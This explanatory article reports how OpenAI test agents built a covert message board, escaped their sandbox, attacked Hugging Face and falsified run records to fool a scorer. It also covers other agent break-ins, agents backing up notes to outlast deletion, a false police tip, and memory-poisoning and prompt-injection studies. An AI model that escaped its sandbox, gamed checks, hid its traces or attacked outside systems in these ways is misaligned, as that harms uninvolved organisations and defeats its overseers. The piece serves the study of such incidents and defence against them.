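Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that people can download. On 16 July 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that the intruder was probably a large group of its own agents, whose hacking ability it had been testing. Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another.

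Two long accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs events from the agents' messages and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

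### One feature out of three

The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent gets software with a known flaw and has to use it to obtain a "flag", a string of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability.

The agents' tools included a command line and a package installer. They had no direct internet access, so packages came from Artifactory, an internal store of copies of public software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its own container, a sealed-off environment on a shared machine, with no way to contact the others. OpenAI's description of the set-up includes no memory that carries over between runs.

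From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to persevere and to collaborate with other agents.

Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. There are 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other were among them.

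### From notepad to message board

Every agent could reach Artifactory, and OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to install packages. The login also let them write files, so Artifactory was a shared store, much like the invoice folder in the example of the two accounting agents. Agents had begun using it that way two months before the attack.

On 8 May, during training, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from linked documents that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and the attempt left a file in the store that was not meant for anyone. OpenAI has since found one stray file from April. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents exploring the store found such notes and started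 to add their own.

The agents of 8 and 12 May did much the same thing technically, since both wrote a file, but the second agent wrote its file for someone else to read. OpenAI found a similar progression from memory to messaging elsewhere in its training runs. Agents left notes in shared systems, often as memory aids for themselves, and agents that came across the notes inferred that other agents were present.

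Agents could share the notes without breaking into anything. But by 26 May they had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly with the help of what they had read in it, and by 26 June they had administrator rights over it. One OpenAI team noticed the messages in late May. On 27 June security staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not have to stop. On 4 July the agents' traffic took Artifactory down. OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the notes, and resumed its hacking tests the next day.

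### The second board

On 8 July an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 was stuck on an impossible task. It found that it could create folders in the new store and see traces of other agents there. Eventually it realised that a folder's name could carry a message, and used one to ask whether anyone had an idea. OpenAI dates the first entry on the board to 16:01 UTC, while Wijk and colleagues put the first message at about 23:00. Both may be right, because the agent spent about seven hours creating test folders before it wrote to anyone.

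Other agents had started a smaller board a few hours before PHASEONE10841 started its own, but PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. PHASEONE10841's board grew much faster, and after three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one new arrival wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had taken part, only a few per cent of all the agents in the test, and they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

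Within hours the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. An agent could have submitted the calculated flag and received full marks. But the agents had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that the automated scorer would also check the record of each run and reject any flag that an agent had not obtained through the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but most of what the agents on the board did over the next four days, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to get around it.

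The mistake also gave the agents a reason to cooperate. They were working on many different tasks, but a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Agents whose records already contained a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because they assumed the scorer would disqualify them. These agents also wanted a way to remove the evidence.

### The attack

At about 08:00 on 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that seemed to hold records of another model's attempts at a similar test. It asked the board whether anyone had login details. The next morning, in response, an agent called 38148c found and posted working credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two. For the rest of that day agents asked for access to private datasets but mostly did not get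 it.

Early on 11 July, an agent called 38148c got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted its version. A third dropped another project and set up a place on the board for work on Hugging Face. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. Shortly after 16:00, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's machines and became one of the main organisers. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

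About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories and some other internal data. Their base for the attack was another organisation's rented cloud server, which they had broken into on 9 July. The damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe. One agent that could delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines wrote that this would pose huge ethical risks and held back, but it kept using stolen credentials.

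At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigation classed as the most important organisers. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but suspect that some outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the cause did not come until 19 July.

### Notes that outlived their authors

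PHASEONE10841 had a limited budget and would lose its context when the budget ran out. About ten hours after the first message, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget appeared on the board. It also called itself PHASEONE, with a different ending that OpenAI has redacted. It asked for the older agent's notes, so PHASEONE10841 compressed its findings and unfinished projects into a file and posted it in pieces. The new agent noted in its reasoning that it did not need to inspect a certain piece of code because PHASEONE10841 had already done so.

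The successor then became the board's first big organiser. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received a job that originated with the successor.

This handover was both memory and communication. The successor resumed the work from notes, but a different agent had written them and was still running. There seems little point in asking which of the two was responsible.

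In other cases memory mattered more clearly on its own. Sometimes an agent's container reset, which returned the agent to an earlier state and wiped what it had recently done, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent found messages there that it had evidently written but had no record of sending. Some agents appear to have responded to the resets by backing up their notes on the board, using it as they would a built-in memory feature.

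The store also connected agents that never ran at the same time. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the attackers out, agents based on a different unreleased OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in Artifactory. The later agents had no memory of the attack, but they used the keys and code to regain administrator rights.

However, what they found included a working key, which was more useful than information about how to get one would have been. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials on 13 July, every note about them was still on the board, but none of the notes gave access to anything. One agent reported that its token was now invalid. As with the hotel agent's saved password, the attack depended on standing permission as well as memory.

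### How the agents organised themselves

Within hours, a few posts about Hugging Face on the Artifactory board redirected hundreds of its agents to a new target. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the board's traffic concerned the attack. Moltbook's agents posted far more but showed little sign of coordination.

By Wijk and colleagues' rough classification, agents used about half of their messages to share information or ideas and a quarter to ask for something. Around 5% were explicit coordination, such as plans, claims to a task and requests to wait. Agents often picked their own "lane" of the work without much thought about whether it would help their own task.

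The agents also invented procedures as problems came up. The board's list of messages soon became too long to read comfortably, so on 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave messages for it. Nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and others began sending messages to its mailbox. More agents saw mailboxes and made their own, and by the end of 13 July more than 19,000 messages had gone through them.

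The agents developed a system of owners, holds and vetoes for shared resources. In one case, a team had stored a file that only its owner, agent B, was allowed to replace. The file vanished and B did not respond. Another member, D, had a backup but initially held off restoring it because of the rule. D looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no objection and restored the file. B later returned and thanked D.

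Vetoes could even restrain the agents. One agent found it had access to an email account on the server they had taken over, and asked on the board whether it could write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access), and the first agent complied. The objection was strange, since the agents were already in the middle of a break-in, but it shows that they thought they needed each other's permission. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

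On 13 July an agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an action that nobody had intended. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, so that readers could check that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. Nineteen agents published keys and together signed 429 messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

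### Agents that risked their own task

Some experiments required an agent willing to ruin its own chances. For example, an agent had to disable its own target program to test whether a reset would replace it with an easier one, and if the idea was wrong, the agent would almost certainly fail. Organisers assigned "recruiters" to look for agents that had little budget left or considered themselves poisoned. One volunteer received approval on condition that it accepted "permadeath". A recruiter told another volunteer, which was having second thoughts, that the result would "save hundreds".

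Early on 9 July, an agent called 62370 urged another, 53927, to try to force a reset of its own container. 53927 agreed, announced the test and sent no further messages. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat it. The group lost one run but learned from it, which a single agent could not have done because no other agent would have been there to see what happened.

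The language of sacrifice can overstate what these agents gave up, which was a chance of a good score that many of them had already written off. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero", before it agreed. But some agents helped when it brought them no benefit, and Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of the free-riding one might expect in a group this size.

### What tools made possible

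OpenAI gave the agents tools, and the agents used them to create the other two features, persistent memory and inter-agent communication. Every message on the board was the result of a tool call. If the agents had only been able to produce text, they could not have created folders in Artifactory or read each other's, so they would have had no board, handover or shared notes. Each would have worked on its puzzle alone until its budget ran out.

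If OpenAI had instead given the agents a message board and a memory, but no way to run code or reach another machine, they could have exchanged theories about the scorer but not tested them. They also could not have connected to Hugging Face to use stolen credentials.

Agents can get further with tools but no board. On 13 May, an agent that needed a file used an exposed Hugging Face login it had found. As far as OpenAI's account shows, it had no help. On 9 July, two agents broke out of their sandboxes independently. Individual agents also made the most important discoveries in the attack, and one of them, 38148c, was responsible for both the first credentials and the first leak of data.

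The board made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others, including some that might never have made it themselves. OpenAI describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that read protected data on Hugging Face with a credential it got from the board. The board also determined the target. Agent 38148c looked for Hugging Face credentials because another agent had asked for them.

### What a lone agent could not have done

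Wijk and colleagues think agents using the board reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents built altered, solvable versions of many target programs, extracted information about the scorer, developed tools for falsifying parts of their own records, and maintained shared routes to the internet. Wijk and colleagues say the board also played a critical role in the break-in at Hugging Face, but they do not list the break-in among these milestones. They add that further experiments are needed to know how hard the milestones were, and that some of the coordination may have distracted the agents more than it helped.

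The evidence for the need for other agents varies a good deal from one step to the next.

| Step | What other agents contributed | Could one agent have done it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking out of the sandbox | Possibly nothing | Yes, probably: OpenAI reports two independent cases |
| Finding credentials for Hugging Face | The request to look for them | Probably |
| Running code on Hugging Face's machines | Credentials, tested methods, a base outside OpenAI | Unclear |
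| Falsifying records of tool calls | Improvements by at least a dozen agents | In a simple form: at least three seem to have managed it before the method spread |
| Learning how the scorer starts | Someone still running to receive the report | No |

The last row is the clearest case of something that required memory, tools and messages together. The scorer runs only after an agent submits its answer, and submission ends the agent's run, so no agent can watch its own scoring. To get around this, an agent called 49903 suggested leaving behind a small program that would post a report to the board once scoring began. The report would come too late to help 49903, but others could read it.

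Several early attempts on 9 July confirmed that the idea worked, but they revealed little more than that something had read the flag. The attempts on 10 July failed. Early on 11 July, a volunteer agent, with technical help from at least half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that starts the scorer. This required a tool to run the program, a channel to carry the report, and a store to keep the report until somebody looked. Giving a single agent a larger budget would not have replaced them.

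The result was also tiny for the effort involved. Minutes before submitting, 49903, which had come up with the idea, deleted its own program because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the value to everyone else.

### Where coordination failed

Agents repeated each other's work, overwrote each other's files and quarrelled about it. One of them proposed a risky step and promised to wait for vetoes, but gave the others only about 40 seconds to respond. Several programs meant to report on the scorer went off when their own authors touched the flag, and those authors had to post apologies. One agent predicted the next wave of container resets from almost no data and told a whole team to prepare for it, but the wave did not arrive.

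The attack on Hugging Face gave the agents nothing they could use against the scorer. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined at the peak. It labelled 97 of them as interested in the scorer, but many had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. The successor to PHASEONE10841 hoped that Hugging Face's network might be connected to the target programs. It sent agents to look, but they found no connection, and the successor seems to have lost interest.

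By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, though they might have with more time, since most of the leading organisers stopped without warning on the 12th. Wijk and colleagues did find that the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 agent transcripts, about 7%, apparently all as small tests. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the outside researchers' findings, which came from transcripts OpenAI gave them, unless the two are describing different logs or periods.

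The largest failure was the false belief that started the attack. A thousand agents with a shared memory never discovered that the check they feared did not exist. An agent could have submitted a calculated flag and passed, but submitting would have ended its run, and the others would not have seen the score. The later reporting programs were partly meant to find out whether a volunteer had passed or failed. Until one of those programs succeeded, each new agent picked up the error from the board along with the discoveries.

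### How much the two accounts can establish

The investigation was quick and narrow. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the text, but the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

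The researchers' first sets of transcripts, about 285 in all, contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much larger collection, chosen by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. To check how complete this was, the researchers took 100 messages at random and tried to trace who wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more, so the collection is probably close to complete for the main board.

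Three people could not read all that in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Its reports alone ran to well over a thousand pages. One researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. It made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were. The message counts come from simpler methods and are more reliable than the stories about teamwork. The figure of 700 attackers falls between the two in reliability, because it comes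 from the AI system's labelling of transcripts.

The second account does not fully make up for this, because the two may rely on the same evidence where they describe the same event. OpenAI drew partly on the outside researchers' work, and the researchers neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor tried to confirm it.

Neither account includes a comparison group. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, which OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted, so they could not run the test again without the board. Their final collection covers agents that found the board, and they did not analyse the tens of thousands that had similar tools but never found it. Checking whether any of those agents attacked outside systems on their own would reveal more about what messaging contributed than reading more messages from the agents that found the board.

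## Which of the three were present in other incidents?

Nobody has rerun the Hugging Face attack without the message board, so the closest comparison is with other cases in which agents did something that the people affected had not allowed. The table compares eight of them. Its entries are judgements based on published accounts, not classifications by the companies or agencies involved. "Provided" means that an operator supplied the feature, and "improvised" means that agents created it from something else. "None reported" means that an account of the agent's actions mentions no such feature. "Unknown" means that the cited accounts don't address the feature or have too little detail to tell.

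| Incident | Persistent memory | Tools | Messages between agents | Human direction | Known harm | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | Available; use unknown | Provided | Available; use unknown | Operators assigned the attacks | Some of about 30 attempted break-ins succeeded | Anthropic banned the accounts |
| German wiki, May to July 2026 | Improvised | Web access provided, meant for reading | Improvised | Test task; nobody asked for a message board | Clean-up work for a volunteer site | Probably OpenAI |
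| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | Unknown | Provided | None reported | Research task; nobody asked for a break-in | Agent read non-public files | Unknown |
| Anthropic's three organisations, from April 2026 | None reported | Provided; internet access by mistake | None reported | Told to attack fictional targets | Stolen data and credentials; malicious code on 15 systems | One agent stopped itself; a registry removed the code; otherwise unknown |
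| UK AI Security Institute tests, July 2026 | Improvised | Provided, with internet access | Improvised | Told to solve a hacking exercise | None identified | A human reviewer; then the institute ended all runs |
| Gym bookings, reported August 2026 | Unknown | Provided | None reported | User wanted a class | A customer lost a waiting-list place | Unknown |
| Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | Unknown | Provided | Unknown | Told never to give up; not told to break in | Unknown | Unknown |
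| Email-copying scripts, autumn 2026 | Unknown; context reset | Provided | None reported | Unknown | None | The agent never ran the scripts |

Every agent in the table had tools, but this is hardly evidence that tools are necessary for harm, because a model that can only produce text cannot file a form or enter a server and so never appears in a list like this. The messages column is more informative because it varies. The memory column mostly reflects how little companies publish about memory.

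### Break-ins by single agents

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June (18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health insurance programme. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

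OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or established lasting access. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor and the agent's dealings with three other websites, including the institute's, "entirely normal". Given the later timeline, "entirely normal" was generous. The agent may have obtained only public information from the institute, but it had tried to get more.

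Anthropic found a more damaging set of cases when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of real organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The agents were told to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information, and were also told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

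In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which fifteen real systems ran in the hour or so before the public registry removed it. The agent used credentials stolen from one of those systems, a security company's scanner, to continue its attack. An unreleased model broke into a third company, worked out that the target was real, and stopped.

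Four Opus runs attacked the same company, although Anthropic mentions no messages between these agents and no notes carried from one run to the next. The runs shared a model, a scenario and a misleading coincidence of names, which was apparently enough to lead them to the same target. Someone who saw only the victim's records might well have suspected coordination.

OpenAI's models made much the same mistake in another of Irregular's tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that they had internet access by accident and broke into a real website that shared its name with a fictional company. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* also lists a Gemini model that breached three real companies in May after a configuration error. That entry is one sentence long and gives enough detail to code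 only tool use.

The Medicare and Anthropic cases are documented well enough to show that an agent can enter real systems without permission even when it isn't communicating with other agents, though none of them came close to catastrophe.

A single agent can also do harm without breaking into anything. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had filed a false murder tip with the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form against instructions (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). In a more ordinary case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) describes an AI assistant that reserved gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo the change.

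### Messages on other people's websites

In the same months as the Artifactory board, OpenAI's agents ran another message board on the public web. They chose DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Independent researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages and published their findings on 4 September.

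*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the timeline. On 24 May the agents started posting lists of links. A moderator noticed on 2 June and removed what looked like spam. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. Willison infers from the messages that the agents were working against a time limit and left each other answers so that they could finish.

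He thinks the agents were doing a web research test. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) instead describes what was likely a test of hacking ability, and counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names. Other counts are 15,000 edits or more. The number of agents is less certain than the number of messages, since one agent can use several names and several agents can share one. Reports of the duration range from six weeks to two months, perhaps because test edits had appeared on a different wiki on 11 May.

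The moderator had no control over the agents themselves, but deleting the pages they had written removed both their memory and their means of communication. On 19 June the agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ, which would be deleted last, and one agent posted a notice telling others which page to try if the current one vanished.

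The edits stopped on 22 June. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, this followed visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI, so the researchers concluded that employees had probably found the agents and shut them down. But one more burst of edits, on another topic, followed on 1 and 2 July. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, researchers later found at least ten more sites where the agents seem to have left messages.

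It is unclear how the agents found such an obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned where to look during training, so that new agents started with that information. OpenAI has not confirmed this in any account cited here. If he is right, the wiki's location was stored in the model's weights, which substituted for persistent memory, and no one could have removed it by deleting a note.

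The wiki also makes the Medicare case harder to classify. The break-in happened during the wiki's busiest week, and in both cases OpenAI's agents were looking up information on the web. This may be a coincidence, but "none reported" does not rule out that the Medicare agent had read a tip from another agent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) observed a smaller exchange in its own tests. Between 25 and 28 July, some agents trying to solve a hacking exercise took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

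One agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts, which gave them continuing access as well as serving as a form of memory. AISI's security staff ended every run within an hour of noticing unusual traffic, but the public accounts and messages remained, and AISI had to remove them with GitHub's help.

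### People who gave the orders

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that human operators directed. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and sometimes succeeded.

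Piscitello's *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign* explains that the operators assigned work to several instances of Claude Code and gave little direction after that. Underhill's *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) says the AI carried out up to 90% of the intrusion activity. Claude Code gave the attackers all three features. But the operators did the rest of the work and could themselves have kept notes and passed results between instances, so the high automation is only weak evidence that memory or messages between agents were essential.

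The attackers supplied the harmful purpose, whereas in most of the other cases in the table the agents chose harmful methods to pursue a harmless or fictional goal. The attackers relied on a hosted model, so Anthropic could stop them by banning their accounts.

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to find official answers to problems that did not exist in FrontierMath, a mathematics test that Epoch AI runs, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian blog post that relays a BleepingComputer article, reports that about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website on 20 October. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

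Epoch AI set up a "hotline" through which agents could write to its staff. In three hours, it received 487 messages and recorded 36,411 requests to a part of the site that it had prepared as a test. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, some agents noticed the switch and found their way back to the real one. The agents' instructions were an obvious source of this persistence. It is not known whether the agents wrote to one another.

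### When an agent forgets

Losing information can also cause accidents. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted messages from an inbox after compaction dropped an instruction. Better memory would probably have prevented this, because an agent has to remember its restrictions as well as its goal throughout a long task. An owner who limits an agent's memory as a precaution might therefore make this kind of accident more likely.

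On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts after a context reset to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected that training models to resist prompt injections had caused the behaviour, but was uncertain. The reset came before the behaviour but did not necessarily cause it.

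In February, another OpenClaw agent published a post attacking a software maintainer. Damaging a person's reputation this way does not require a second agent, because people can read the post.

### What messages changed

The cases with the most messages were not the most harmful. DseWiki's agents exchanged thousands of messages, and the main known result was a mess on a nearly abandoned website. A single Mythos 5 agent, with no reported help, got malicious code onto 15 real systems. The Hugging Face attack involved both a busy board and a serious break-in, which is rare among the documented cases.

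Messages had more to do with how long an activity lasted. The Medicare break-in took about an hour, whereas agents used DseWiki on and off for almost six weeks. No agent had to run that long, because new agents could use what earlier ones had posted. But long activity does not always depend on messages. AISI traced most of its 19 actions, which occurred over about three days, to a single sustained effort by one agent.

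An agent working alone can also recover from setbacks within a run. The Medicare agent moved to a second website after the first refused it, and Mythos 5 tried several ways of opening an email account before one worked. Messages and shared stores helped agents recover when a run ended or a page was lost. DseWiki's agents had backup copies, and AISI's later agents had accounts they had not created. In the Anthropic cases, by contrast, each new run apparently had to start again.

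Communication between agents adds to the cleanup after an incident. Stopping an isolated agent may still leave a stolen password or a file on someone's server, but no other agent has instructions for using it. When agents have exchanged messages, the operator also has to find where those messages were left, including on sites that belong to strangers. OpenAI apparently shut down the wiki agents in June, but outside researchers were still finding new sites in September.

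The contrast is far from a controlled comparison because the incidents involved different models, tasks, operators and security settings. OpenAI was also running many agents at once on similar tasks, so the agents had useful information to share with each other. A message board may therefore be partly a result of running so many agents, rather than the reason the activity became large.

### Why the incidents do not yield a rate

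Two of the organisations published the number of runs they examined, but their figures don't give a consistent rate of agent misbehaviour. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12, which is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's proportion.

The Anthropic and AISI figures measure different things. Anthropic counted successful access to real organisations, mostly from tests that it thought were offline. AISI also counted attempts, and its agents had open internet access and no instruction against using it on outsiders. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI's results varied greatly by model, with unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the five other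 models.

Both organisations had also switched off filters that protect the public versions of the models. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have blocked what its agents did. If so, the figures are weak evidence about ordinary use. AISI cannot say how likely the behaviour is in other settings, and it is unsure when its agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

Companies also choose which incidents to disclose, and when. OpenAI had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August, but waited until 10 September to email a Services Australia inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours later. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) reports that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before outsiders published the story. In October the company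 disclosed four more incidents involving financial, medical and government data. It had rated two of them critical, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, has collected 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026), so counts for the most recent months will be too low. Only 24% of the incidents came with a full explanation of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

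Manifold also found that 92% of core details about the agents' set-up were missing or incomplete. Investigators need those details to tell whether an agent had a memory or worked with another agent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) had already recommended that developers keep such information and give it to investigators on request. It also treats agents' written reasoning as a way to identify causes, but outsiders rarely see that reasoning. US law does not require companies to report these incidents. The EU's AI Act requires the providers of some powerful models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the worst, but the European Commission would not say when it received OpenAI's report on the wiki.

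The way people search also affects what they find. The researchers who discovered the wiki messages were looking for websites that agents could write to, so they were bound to find agents that wrote in public. Anthropic searched for runs with unexpected internet access and found break-ins. Neither search would have found two agents exchanging notes in a private company folder.

The main gap in the evidence is that nobody publishes how many agents had memory, tools and inter-agent messaging and did nothing unusual. Suppose half of all reported incidents involved all three. That would be no sign of added risk if half of all agents had them, but the combination would look very dangerous if only one agent in a hundred did.

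## What do experiments show about each of the three and their combinations?

Experimenters decide which agents get a feature and how often to run the test, so they can count the agents that did nothing wrong, which writers of incident reports cannot do. Most experiments start with an agent that already has tools, then add memory, hostile text or more agents. But the best-known claim about a dangerous combination rests on a different kind of evidence and concerns a different set of three features.

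### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out. The argument is close to a proof, because this kind of theft requires all three. The attacker needs data worth taking, a way to instruct the agent, such as a prompt injection in an email or web page, and a way to get the data out. For example, an agent that reads hostile web pages and can send email has nothing to leak if it has no access to private data.

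The evidence is a long list of products that researchers had attacked in this way since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack, Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub's MCP server. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. The models could still treat hostile text as an instruction, but the theft no longer worked. These fixes come close to a repeated test of whether the theft requires a route out, though they were not controlled experiments.

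The trifecta doesn't correspond to memory, tools and messages. An agent can get all three parts of the trifecta from tools alone, and GitHub's MCP server supplied all three. A message from another agent is only one of many sources of untrusted content. The trifecta therefore supports the general idea that a combination can be dangerous when its parts are not, but it doesn't support the claim that memory, tools and messages form such a combination.

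Palo Alto Networks proposed persistent memory as a fourth element and called it an "accelerant", but offered no experiment. Unlike Willison's three elements, which are preconditions for data theft, memory is an enabling factor, because an attacker can steal data in one session from an agent that has no memory.

*Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* is by Irregular, the security firm whose misconfigured tests led to several of the break-ins described above. It restates the trifecta as authority, exposure and action, which covers deleted files and unauthorised spending as well as theft. In one example, an agent copies a hostile Moltbook post into the checklist it reads every half hour, so a single post becomes a recurring task. This wider version works less well as a warning, because almost any useful agent has some authority, reads outside material and acts.

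### Planted memories

Two earlier studies showed that an agent can be attacked through its memory. In *AgentPoison*, Zhaorun Chen and colleagues (2024) put malicious records into the stores that three kinds of agent searched for guidance. They reported an average attack success rate above 80%, with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned. The attacker needed a way to write to the store. Dong and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement with MINJA, in which the attacker only talks to the agent as an ordinary user and the agent saves the harmful records itself.

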